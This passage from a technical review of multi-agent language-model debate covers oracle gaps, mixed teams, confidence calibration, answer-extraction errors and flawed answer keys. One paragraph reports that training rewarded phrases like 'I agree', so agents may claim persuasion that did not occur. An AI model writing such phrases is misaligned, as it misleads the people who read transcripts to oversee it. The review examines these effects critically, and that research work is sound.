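Bertalanič and Fortuna's last measure is the oracle gap. Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one of the ten agents has the correct answer, and the gap is oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the team's vote. They interpret the gap as knowledge that the team had but discarded because its agents conformed. If so, the gap should be smaller under self-revision, where agents can't see one another, but on MMLU-Hard it was larger for all three models.

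| MMLU-Hard | Oracle gap, debate | Oracle gap, self-revision | Oracle gap, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 13.7 points | 21.0 points | 25.0 points |
| Ministral | 19.0 points | 22.7 points | 23.3 points |
| Llama | 24.3 points | 41.7 points | 46.0 points |

The oracle gap grows when agents give more varied answers, and some of those answers will be right by luck. If ten agents guessed independently and at random among four options, at least one would be correct 94% of the time. A small gap can also mean that all the agents settled on the same wrong answer. The gap therefore reflects variety and luck as well as any correct answers the vote discards, so it can't measure conformity.

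Comparing the conditions question by question gives stronger evidence that debate lost correct answers. On GSM-Hard, over three runs of 100 questions each, Ministral's self-revising team was right and its debating team wrong in 100 cases, while the reverse happened in only 17. In 56 of those 100 cases, most of the debating agents had been right before the debate began, so a majority vote on their initial answers would have been correct.

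### Where debate has the best chance

Debate should help mixed teams most, because agents with different weaknesses can supply answers that copies of one model would miss. Ferreira and colleagues tested five kinds of mixed team on four benchmarks and compared debate with a vote among the same models each time. Of the 20 comparisons, five significantly favoured the vote and one significantly favoured debate. In that one, a five-agent team made from four models, with the weakest used twice, gained 2.8 points over the vote on MMLU. One positive result among 20 could be luck, although its confidence interval, from 0.9 to 4.6 points, isn't especially close to zero. In a separate breakdown, debate also beat the vote by 0.44 points in teams made entirely of strong models.

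Mixing models helps even without debate. On some knowledge questions, teams of weak and middling models scored at least ten points above their best member. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points over the best member, while an independent vote gained 16.4.

Not every kind of variety improves accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues also assigned personalities, such as a Zen master or a Roman jurist, to copies of one model. Three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, compared with debate without personalities. Varied personalities recovered some of the loss but produced no overall benefit.

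Debate should also do better when agents can check an answer more easily than produce it, as with a worked calculation. One result in *The Cost of Consensus* fits this idea. A mixed team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after self-revision, while teams made up of only one of these models scored 39.3% and 20.7% after debate. The mixed team's result comes from a single run of 100 questions, and a team of Qwen and Llama agents showed no such gain.

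In other experiments, however, debate did worse than voting on calculations. With Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents, debate fell furthest behind voting on arithmetic, the task whose answers were easiest to check. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Llama scored 83.3% on GSM8K by voting and 60.7% by debating. That debate split its 960 tokens into turns of 64 to 192 tokens, which may have left too little room for a full calculation, and a checkable answer doesn't help agents that lack the space or ability to check it.

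Finally, a system could hold a debate only where it is likely to help. Hu and colleagues looked for such cases in 300 MuSiQue questions. Llama's debate was right and its vote wrong on 47 questions, and the reverse happened on 37. For Ministral, the counts were 27 and 33. The wins and losses nearly cancelled, leaving debate 3.4 points ahead of the vote for Llama and two points behind for Ministral. The debate and the vote were separate runs, so these disagreements are not answer flips, and two separate votes would also have disagreed on some questions. The counts come from the paper's breakdown by voting pattern and match its accuracy scores, unlike some of the percentages in its text.

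Using the answer key to choose the best of a single answer, a vote and a debate for each question would have raised accuracy by about 14 points over using the best method throughout. Part of that gain is luck, because any extra attempt is sometimes right by chance. A real system has to choose without the key. Hu and colleagues tried a simple rule that held a debate only when the three samples all gave different answers. It beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

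They conclude that debate is safe on questions where all three samples give different answers. For Llama, debate turned a correct vote into a wrong answer on only 2.7% of these questions, compared with 14.2% of those where the samples were unanimous. However, the vote was rarely correct when all three samples differed, so debate had few correct votes to overturn.

| Share of correct votes that debate lost | All three samples agreed | All three samples differed |
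|---|---|---|
| Llama | 18 of 66 (27%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Ministral | 8 of about 73 (11%) | 9 of about 18 (50%) |

These harmful rates, calculated from the published counts, show a different pattern for Ministral, which was much more likely to abandon correct answers when the samples disagreed. Debating such questions may still be sensible, since the vote is usually wrong and there are few correct answers to lose. But a developer shouldn't assume that agents are better at keeping correct answers on these questions.

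The rule also misses most of the questions on which debate could help. Of Llama's 47 wins, 31 came where at least two samples agreed, including 17 where all three gave the same wrong answer. To find these, Hu and colleagues prompted Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then to keep or change that answer. Llama changed all 127 of its answers, 66 of which had been correct. It may change its answers too readily when challenged, or it may have followed the wording of the prompt. Because it changed every answer, the test could not identify which questions needed a debate.

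## Whether a group's confidence matches its accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with low confidence, because the user then has a reason to check it. Debate changes both a group's confidence and its accuracy, but not necessarily by the same amount. It can make the group's answers slightly better while making its confidence a much poorer guide to which answers are right.

### Where a group's confidence comes from

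The simplest measure of a group's confidence is the share of agents that give the group's answer. If four of five agents answer B, the group's confidence in B is 80%. This figure needs no extra output from the models, but it goes up whenever agents copy one another.

Researchers can also ask each agent to state its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100, or use the probability that a model assigns to each token as it writes. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, multiply the probabilities of the answer's n tokens and take the nth root, so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. An answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6. The answer comes after the agent's written reasoning, so this score may mostly reflect how clearly the reasoning points to that answer, even if the reasoning is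 wrong.

An agent's stated confidence can differ widely from the probability it assigns to the same answer. For example, five agents might all answer B and each state a confidence of 95, while assigning B a probability of 0.7.

Output probabilities can also separate two kinds of uncertainty that a count of answers mixes together. The usual method subtracts the average entropy of the individual agents from the entropy of their averaged probabilities. The difference measures how much the agents' probabilities differ from one another. Researchers often call this difference epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, and call the agents' average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* applies these terms to debate.

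Suppose one agent gives A a 90% chance and B 10%, while another gives the reverse. Their average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). Of this, 0.47 bits lie within the agents and 0.53 between them. If both agents were instead at 50–50, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would lie within the agents. In either case, sampling one answer from each agent could produce one A and one B.

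If debate then moves both members of the first pair to 90% on A, the uncertainty between them disappears and the total falls to 0.47 bits. The total falls by the same amount whether A is right or wrong, so the drop is evidence of convergence but not of learning.

### Three measures of calibration

Suppose five agents debate 100 yes/no questions, and a researcher measures the group's confidence as the share of agents who back the majority answer. In this invented example, debate raises unanimity much faster than accuracy.

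| Agents behind the group's answer | Questions before debate | Correct before debate | Questions after debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 30 | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 of 5 | 30 | 27 | 85 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 100 | 73 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence into bins. It takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages those differences, weighting each bin by its size:

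ECE = Σ (number in bin / total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Before the debate, accuracy was 55%, 73.3% and 90% in the bins with 60%, 80% and 100% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 6.7 + 0.3 × 10, or 7 percentage points. After the debate, it was 23 points, nearly all of it from the 21 unanimous wrong answers.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A unanimous wrong answer has a squared difference of 1, the maximum, while a wrong answer backed by three of five agents, a confidence of 0.6, has one of 0.36. The confidence gap is the average confidence in correct answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones.

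| Measure | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 73% |
| Average confidence | 78% | 96% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 7 points | 23 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.190 | 0.250 |
| Confidence gap (higher is better) | 11.8 points | 2.6 points |

A group's ECE can be zero even when its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check. This would happen if the group reported 73% confidence, its accuracy after the debate, in every answer. The Brier score for that constant is 0.197, better than the 0.250 for the agreement shares. A user who treated the agreement share as the probability that an answer was correct would therefore have done worse than one who assumed 73% every time. Before the debate, the agreement shares did better than a constant 71%, with a score of 0.190 against 0.206.

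### Agreement and stated confidence after debate

*The Cost of Consensus*, which compared ten debating agents with ten that revised alone, reports both agreement and stated confidence. Each cell in the table gives the self-revision figure followed by the debate figure, in percentage points. The second column is calculated from the published averages.

| Model and benchmark | Agreement minus team accuracy | Stated confidence minus agents' accuracy | Confidence gap between right and wrong agents |
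|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 12.0 → 24.7 | 43.7 → 41.8 | 3.4 → 2.4 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 5.5 → 28.3 | 56.0 → 52.4 | 9.3 → 7.4 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 6.9 → 21.6 | 60.6 → 83.7 | 5.9 → 1.9 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 15.0 → 29.4 | 31.3 → 35.2 | 4.2 → 1.4 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 16.3 → 34.6 | 43.4 → 40.9 | 3.1 → 1.5 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 18.8 → 21.5 | 34.7 → 39.9 | 2.5 → 0.5 |

In every row, agreement exceeded accuracy by more after debate than before. The ECE of these agreement shares must be at least as large as the differences in the table. It could be larger, because comparing only the averages lets overconfidence in some bins cancel underconfidence in others.

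Most of Qwen's 29.4-point excess on MMLU-Hard was probably there before the debate, though, because agreement started at 87.2%. The initial excess would have been as small as 15 points only if a vote on the initial answers was right about 72% of the time, and a single agent scored only 57.3%.

Stated confidence was even less informative. Average confidence was between 93.5 and 99.3 for Qwen and Ministral in every condition, and between 84.7 and 90.2 for Llama. In the most extreme case, Ministral's debating agents stated an average confidence of 98.1 on GSM-Hard while only 14.4% of them were right. Depending on the model, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the confidence scores were exactly 100 even before the agents had read anything from their peers. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten agents gave the same score.

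Scores this close to the maximum have almost no room to rise, so most of the changes in overconfidence come from changes in accuracy. Overconfidence was lower after debate than after self-revision in three of the six rows, because the average agent was more accurate there. Qu and colleagues also found that a model's confidence does not necessarily rise when the model follows its peers.

The confidence gap between right and wrong agents narrowed in all six rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to sycophancy that raises confidence whether or not the answer is correct, but their control makes that explanation doubtful. When agents read text about unrelated questions, the gap was also smaller than under self-revision in all six rows, and in four of them it was no larger than after debate. Peers can't have persuaded those agents of an answer, so reading other agents' text, or having a longer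 prompt, seems to be enough to narrow the gap.

### Correcting the confidence that agents report

Several methods make debating systems' confidence more accurate, though most of the improvement comes from steps other than the debate. Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each agent answered alone, then the two took turns over two further rounds. They saw each other's reasoning, answers and confidence scores, and were prompted to pay special attention to the scores. The system returned the answer of whichever agent ended with the higher confidence.

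The confidence scores came from token probabilities or from the agents' own statements. Before displaying the scores, the system corrected them with Platt scaling, which converts a raw score s into a probability σ(As + B), where σ is the logistic function. Lin and Hooi chose A and B using initial answers to a separate set of questions. If a model's answers with a score of 95 were right 70% of the time, the system would show its peer a score near 70 for those answers.

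| Final ECE with Llama, in points | Uncorrected | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, token probability | 19.4 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, stated confidence | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| BIGGSM (long calculations), token probability | 37.2 | 7.1 |
| BIGGSM, stated confidence | 37.0 | 22.6 |

Platt scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) in all 16 combinations of partner, benchmark and type of score. The corrected and uncorrected figures both come from debates, so the difference between them measures the effect of the scaling, not of debate. Without the correction, the systems were badly calibrated after debating. Another method, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of similar scores, sometimes made the calibration of stated confidence worse.

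The corrected scores also became less useful for settling disputes as the debate went on. With Phi-4 on MMLU, when the agents gave different answers and exactly one was right, the right one had the higher token-based score in 66.8% of cases at first and in 57.5% after one round. Without correction, the figure fell from 60.8% to 27.3%, so after that round the more confident agent was usually wrong. The easier disputes had presumably ended by then, which would explain part of the fall.

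One of their transcripts shows how models can use confidence as support twice in the same argument. On a question about crops at ancient Chinese sites, GPT-4o-mini chose an option that included maize, and Llama objected that maize came from the Americas. GPT-4o-mini accepted this sound objection, but also cited Llama's higher score. Llama then cited GPT-4o-mini's concession, and later its own score of 85, as further support for its answer, though neither was evidence about the crops. Llama's calibrated score stayed at about 85 throughout, which was right because GPT-4o-mini had only repeated Llama's own argument.

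*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trains agents to state better confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. The model first learns from examples in which the target confidence is the level of agreement among repeated samples. Reinforcement learning then rewards high confidence in correct answers and penalises it heavily in wrong ones. A further stage also rewards correct final answers, to teach agents to use their peers' scores. The group's answer is the majority vote in the last round.

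Training the models to state their confidence reduced ECE from 25.7 to 16.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.7 to 15.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, on questions chosen to be difficult. Accuracy rose by only about one point, so the models mainly learned to judge their answers better. These figures compare models before and after training, so they don't measure how debate changes a group's calibration. The paper's Brier scores are unreliable. It reports 0.046 for the trained Qwen model, which was right 57.8% of the time and gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 75% of the time. A model with those results cannot have a Brier score below about 0.052.

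The second stage of training caused some agents to stop discussing their peers' reasoning and give only an answer, so the experimenters added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". An agent trained this way may write those words even when no argument changed its answer, which matters to anyone who reads transcripts for signs of persuasion.

### Combining several agents' confidence

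*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method, Collaborative Calibration, in which agents adjust their confidence during the discussion. Six agents with different prompts and tools first answer and give a confidence score. A second set of agents, all running on GPT-3.5, then argues for those answers, with more agents assigned to the more common ones. These agents rate one another's arguments, and each reads one argument for its position and one against. Each then votes again, explains whether its confidence should change and gives a new score. The system returns the majority answer and averages the agents' final confidence.

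The table compares this method with an ordinary vote among six GPT-3.5 answers that also used stated confidence.

| Task | ECE, vote → deliberation | Brier score, vote → deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.657 → 0.086 | 0.620 → 0.213 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.055 → 0.070 | 0.050 → 0.062 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.053 → 0.035 | 0.094 → 0.129 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.052 → 0.026 | 0.098 → 0.126 |
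| Date understanding | 0.092 → 0.055 | 0.162 → 0.130 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 → 0.132 | 0.201 → 0.203 |

ECE improved on five of the six tasks, but the Brier score got worse on four. On SciQ and AmbigQA, average confidence matched accuracy more closely within each bin, but the probabilities got worse overall. Yang and colleagues conclude that deliberation helps based on the ECE results, though someone reading only the Brier scores would probably conclude that it hurts.

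The large improvement on GSM8K may have little to do with discussion, because some of the first set of agents wrote programs to solve arithmetic problems and the voting baseline did not. A fairer test compares the same system before and after its agents deliberate. Yang and colleagues report this comparison only for TriviaQA, where both measures improved. This is real but limited evidence that deliberation can improve calibration, although the final scores were still slightly worse than those of the vote.

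*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) calculates one confidence score for a pair of agents that debate for one round. It takes raw scores from token probabilities or from the agents' statements, and calibrates each model's scores on separate questions. The system then keeps each agent's initial answer unless the agent's confidence in the revised one has risen by more than a learned threshold.

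If the two remaining answers match, the system treats them as independent evidence. With confidence levels c₁ and c₂, the combined confidence is:

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If two agents give the same answer with 80% confidence each, their combined confidence is 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%. If they disagree, the system picks the more confident agent's answer and lowers its confidence score. For example, if one agent is 80% confident and the other is 60% confident, the score falls from 80% to 73%. This figure assumes that exactly one of them is right, so it will tend to be too high on multiple-choice questions, where both can be wrong.

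The 94% is also too high if the agents share mistakes or one has influenced the other. Elahi and colleagues correct for this by raising the combined odds to a power w between 0 and 1, which they estimate from separate questions. The two agents at 80% have odds of 4 to 1 each and 16 to 1 together, or 94%. With w = 0.75, the combined odds fall to 8 to 1, or 89%. With w = 0.5, they fall to 4 to 1, or 80%, so the second agent's agreement adds nothing. Elahi and colleagues report that this discount substantially improved calibration without changing the system's answers.

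Their results also include ordinary debate. The table gives Brier scores based on token probabilities, after a final calibration step for every method. For the single agent and for debate, it reports the score of whichever member of the pair did better on separate questions.

| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Gated and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.132 |
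| VAST (identifying a writer's stance) | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.203 |
| EZStance (the same kind of task) | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.227 |

Ordinary debate made the probabilities worse on these three benchmarks, while the full method made them better than a single agent's. On MMLU, however, ordinary debate improved the score from 0.242 to 0.227. Using only the gate or only the combination did substantially worse than using both. The full method can discard a revision if debate did not raise confidence much, so it succeeds partly by limiting what debate can change.

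### When agreement can serve as a probability

A developer can turn agreement into a probability of being correct by running the system on questions with known answers and recording how often it is right at each level of agreement. In the example with five agents, unanimous answers after debate were right in 64 of 85 cases. If new questions are similar, the system should report about 75% confidence in a unanimous answer instead of 100%. With only 85 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 83%.

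The test has to use the same debate procedure, because agreement depends on how much the agents read. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent see two of its nine peers on MMLU-Hard, final agreement was 81.6%. When each agent saw all nine, agreement was 90.1%, but accuracy was 60.7% both times. A table made from the first setup would give misleading probabilities for the second.

A correction fitted to initial answers may fail after debate for the same reason. Lin and Hooi corrected the stated confidence of GPT-4o-mini and Llama using their initial answers to BIGGSM questions. On those answers, the corrected confidence had an ECE of 2.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.0 for Llama. After the two models debated the test questions, the system's ECE was 22.6. Some of that rise would occur on any new questions, and always choosing the more confident agent favours scores that are too high.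 But a developer who had checked only the initial answers would have expected much better calibration than the system had after debate.

The questions need to match as well. In a small trial with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, agreement after debate was about 98% on both benchmarks, but the group was right on 72% of GSM-Hard questions and 90% of MMLU-Hard ones. *From Debate to Decision* found that the accuracy of early unanimous answers varied similarly across school and professional subjects.

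Recalibration can't recover differences in agreement that debate has removed. If the developer in the example replaces each agreement share with the observed accuracy for that level, the Brier score after debate improves from 0.250 to 0.194. That is barely better than the 0.197 from reporting 73% every time, because 85 of the 100 questions now have the same level of agreement. Applying the same correction to the votes before debate gives 0.185, compared with 0.206 from reporting a constant confidence. A system that uses debate should therefore save its agents' initial answers. The developer can then check how often the final answer is right after a three-to-two initial vote and after a unanimous one, and use those rates to set the confidence even when every debate ends in agreement.

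## Errors from answer extraction, answer keys, contamination and small samples

Flip counts and calibration scores depend not only on the agents but also on the program that extracts an answer from each response and the key that lists the correct answers. Mistakes in either can produce false flips or hide real ones. Training data that contains the test questions can also distort the counts, and many experiments use too few questions to distinguish a small effect from chance.

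### How a program extracts an answer

Agents write free text, so experimenters usually ask them to end with a set phrase, such as "the answer is C". A program then searches for the phrase with a regular expression, a pattern that matches certain strings of characters. *ABCD* (2026) uses four patterns in turn on MMLU-Pro responses. The first matches "answer is", the second matches "Answer:", the third matches the options themselves, and the fourth takes the final sentence. For each pattern, the program keeps the last match. If it finds no answer, it chooses one at random.

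Rules like these are riskier in a debate. Suppose an agent writes, "The answer is B. Agent 3's claim that the answer is C ignores the return trip." The last match is C, so the program records that the agent adopted Agent 3's answer, even though the agent rejected it. First-round responses don't mention peers, so this mistake can only appear once the debate has started. Replacing unreadable answers with random ones also causes false flips. With ten options, an agent that was right at first and then gives no readable answer will appear to make a harmful flip 90% of the time, and some of those random answers will match a peer's.

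A response that reaches its token limit before the last line contains no final answer. A program that compares strings exactly treats "4" and "4.00" as different answers, so it records a flip when an agent only adds two decimal places, and a disagreement when two agents give the same number in different formats.

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used hand-labelled responses to measure how often answer extraction fails. The patterns in the best existing evaluation framework extracted the answer correctly from 74.38% of responses, compared with 93.42% for a small model trained for the task. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2% on GSM8K, depending on which of three frameworks extracted its answers. Half of the study's prompt designs did not ask for a set ending, so extraction should succeed more than 74% of the time in a debate with a strict answer format.

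If a program mistakes one wrong answer for another, it still scores the answer as wrong, so accuracy is unaffected. But wrong-to-wrong flips and peer adoption depend on exactly which answer the agent gave, so an experimenter who counts them needs to check the extracted answers as well as the scores.

### False flips from misread answers

Suppose an agent answers correctly in both rounds, and the program misreads a correct answer as wrong 3% of the time, independently in each round. The program records a false harmful flip when it reads the first answer properly and misreads the second, which has probability 0.97 × 0.03, or about 2.9%. A false beneficial flip is equally likely.

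These errors cancel in the group's accuracy but not in its flip rates. Suppose 80% of agents are always right, 20% are always wrong, and the program never misreads a wrong answer as right. Recorded accuracy is 77.6% in both rounds. The harmful rate is 3.0% and the beneficial rate is 10.4%, even though no agent changed its answer. As with random re-answering, the rates differ only because more answers count as correct than as wrong.

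Counting flips from one round to the next magnifies extraction errors, because a single misreading in a middle round adds two false flips, one in each direction. A program that misreads the same agent's answers in every round lowers that agent's recorded accuracy but creates no false flips, and it can hide real ones.

The errors stop cancelling if extraction gets worse during the debate. If the misreading rate rises from 3% to 12%, an agent that gives the correct answer throughout is recorded as making a harmful flip 11.6% of the time and a beneficial flip 2.6% of the time. Recorded accuracy among such agents falls by nine percentage points, just as it would if peers had talked some of them out of correct answers. Such a rise is a realistic risk because later responses are often longer and discuss more answers.

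### A token limit that mimicked a failed debate

In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten agents either debated or revised their answers alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna initially limited each response to 350 tokens. Because the prompt asked for reasoning first, a long response could be cut off before reaching the answer. The table shows the percentage of unreadable outputs on MMLU-Hard in the first and last rounds.

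| Model | Debate | Self-revision | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 15.4 → 82.2 | 15.4 → 30.3 | 15.4 → 48.6 |
| Qwen | 0.0 → 12.4 | 0.0 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 20.8 |
| Llama | 3.5 → 7.3 | 3.5 → 13.2 | 3.5 → 26.7 |

By the last round of debate, Ministral teams averaged fewer than two readable answers from their ten agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna then raised the token limit to 1,024, and all of Ministral's outputs became readable.

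| Ministral on MMLU-Hard, last round | 350 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy, debate | 40.7% | 62.0% |
| Team accuracy, self-revision | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Agreement after debate | 58.2% | 83.5% |
| Agents matching the most common peer answer | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| Oracle gap after debate | 1.0 point | 19.0 points |

The shorter limit made debate look 26.3 points worse than self-revision, but the gap was only 3.3 points with the longer limit. Self-revision did well even with 30% of its outputs missing, probably because losing three of ten votes has little effect on the result. The shorter limit also made the debating agents look independent, since few of them had a readable answer that could match another agent's.

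The evidence doesn't establish Bertalanič and Fortuna's conclusion that the agents had been conforming all along, in responses too long for the program to read. A response that stops before its final answer can't be checked for agreement, and the measure probably also counts agents that held the majority answer from the start. The 19.5% is slightly higher than the 17.8% of outputs that were readable, so it can't be the number of readable matches divided by the number of all agents. It is safer to conclude that neither accuracy nor conformity was measurable at 350 tokens.

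Missing answers can also count more against self-revision than against debate. Qwen and Llama had more unreadable outputs under self-revision. With the longer limit, Qwen's gap in favour of self-revision grew from 3.7 to 6.0 points. Llama's shrank from 4.0 to 2.7, but its accuracy fell in both conditions, which an increase in the number of readable outputs doesn't explain. On GSM-Hard, at most 0.9% of any model's outputs were unreadable, so Ministral's large loss there must have another cause.

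If some outputs remain unreadable, the experimenter can report a range for the harmful flip rate. Suppose 1,000 agents start out correct, and at the end 890 are still correct, 60 are wrong and 50 have unreadable outputs. The rate is 6.0% if all 50 kept their correct answers and 11.0% if all 50 switched to wrong ones. Excluding those 50 gives 6.3%, which assumes that they flipped at the same rate as the rest.

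### Deciding whether open-ended answers agree

Multiple-choice answers are easier to match than open-ended ones, where an agent may write "JFK" in one round and "John F. Kennedy" in the next. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) compared two ways to score open-ended answers. One searched the first 50 tokens of a response for the answer key's wording, and the other used a language model to judge whether the response was correct. The language model generally gave higher scores because some correct responses did not contain the key's exact words.

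The choice of method did not change that paper's conclusions about which systems were better. Flip counts are more sensitive to this choice because they compare an agent's answers with its own earlier answers. If a system rewords its answers, its average score can stay stable while the scorer marks many individual answers as changed.

Language models used as judges also make mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 judged 84.2% of responses correctly, compared with 78.1% for JudgeLM and 51.9% for PandaLM, two models trained as judges. Current models are probably much better, but these figures are a good reason to check a judge before relying on it. An experimenter can also reduce false flips by showing the judge an agent's first and last answers together, in random order, and asking whether they mean the same thing. If the judge assessed them in separate calls, it might give different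 verdicts on identical answers.

Even a consistent judge can leave it unclear whether a group agrees. Suppose a judge treats "the mid-1990s" as the same answer as both "1994" and "1995", but treats "1994" and "1995" as different answers. Whether three agents with these answers count as unanimous then depends on which pairs the judge compares. Sorting all the answers to a question into categories before counting avoids this, but someone still has to decide how broad each category should be.

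*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) chose between pattern matching and model judges by comparing both with a person's marks on 1,200 responses, 100 from each combination of three models and four benchmarks. A flip study needs the same kind of check in each round and condition, because a judge that agrees with people on 97% of all responses may still do badly on the long ones that agents write late in a debate.

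Judges that label the causes of a failed debate need checking too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compared automatic labels with human ones on 200 failed debates. The automatic labels had F1 scores of 0.91 for broad types of failure and 0.84 for specific ones, where 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but the comparison doesn't show how well the labels work on debates that succeeded.

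### Wrong answer keys

A mistake in the answer key can reverse the meaning of a flip. In the table below, the true answer is B but the key lists C.

| Agent's change | What really happened | What the experimenter records |
|---|---|---|
| B to C | Harmful flip | Beneficial flip |
| C to B | Beneficial flip | Harmful flip |
| B to D | Harmful flip | Wrong-to-wrong flip |
| D to B | Beneficial flip | Wrong-to-wrong flip |
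| D to C | Wrong-to-wrong flip | Beneficial flip |

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts examine 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is flawed, but that only 1.42% has a wrong answer key. In the other flawed questions, the wording or options are unclear (2.91%), more than one option is correct (1.54%), or none is (0.62%). The share of flawed questions varies widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, and 33 had a wrong key.

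Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, sampled questions from 15 benchmarks and inspected each question that at least one leading model got wrong. This method gives a lower bound on the number of flawed questions, because it misses any on which all the models matched the answer key.

| Benchmark | Questions examined | Flawed | Wrong key |
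|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 5,700 | 6.49% (weighted) | 1.42% (weighted) |
| The five subjects in MMLU-Hard | 500 | 23 (4.6%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 (9.0%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 (0.7%) | 0 |

The first two rows come from Gema and colleagues and the last two from Vendrow and colleagues, whose text gives a lower figure of 5% for GSM8K. In a larger set of related labels, the GSM8K figure is 88 of 997 questions, or 8.8%. On these figures, wrong keys are too rare to explain the results on MMLU-Hard. Ambiguous questions are a bigger concern, especially in formal logic, where nine of the 100 sampled questions had more than one correct option. An agent that switches between defensible answers on such a question hasn't become less accurate, but the switch may be recorded as a harmful flip.

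Even a few errors in the answer key can account for a large share of apparent wrong consensus. Suppose the key is wrong for 14 of 1,000 questions, and a group of capable agents unanimously gives the true answer to 12 of those 14. If the group also agrees on a false answer to 30 other questions, the experimenter will record 42 cases of wrong consensus, of which 12 (29%) are correct answers. This share is likely to grow as agents improve, because they make fewer real mistakes while the errors in the key remain.

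Evidence from medical questions suggests that the share can be much higher. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all failed to match the key on 107 questions. On 94 of those, eight or more models chose the same answer. An audit rejected the key as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option in 59 of the 94 cases, and in 45 the reviewer chose the same answer as the models. But the audit was itself model-based. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each question without seeing the other models' answers, and a second reviewer had instructions to defend the published key. These sensible precautions don't help if the auditor has the same misconception as the models it is checking, so human experts would need to confirm the figure.

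An audit can also introduce bias through its choice of questions. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but wrongly, according to the key. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it doesn't measure how common they are in the whole set. In a flip study, checking only the harmful flips would remove false harmful flips but leave false beneficial ones, making debate look better than it was. The experimenter should therefore check flips in both directions and a random sample of answers that didn't change.

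Software can help choose which questions to check. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flag questions whose results don't fit the rest of a benchmark, such as those that generally stronger models are more likely to get wrong. Reviewers found flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. But automatic methods miss many flaws. When *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested other automatic signals on 373 MMLU questions, each signal found only two to four of the nine flaws that experts had marked.

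Answer-key errors matter most when models are close to a perfect score. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before reviewers corrected the benchmark, and second afterwards. A debate among strong agents may produce only a few flips on such a benchmark, so a handful of bad questions could determine whether flips toward or away from the correct answer appear more common.

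### What contamination could change

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions, often with their answers. It can raise a model's score on those questions without improving its ability to solve new ones. Its effects on debate are harder to establish.

Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of memorisation in MMLU. On flawed questions in professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often as on sound questions. A model that had memorised the key would do this, but a simpler explanation is that many of the flawed questions have more than one correct option. Their table lists 11 of the 18 flawed law questions and nine of the 13 flawed logic questions as having this problem. A model can match the key on those by reasoning well and choosing one of the acceptable answers.

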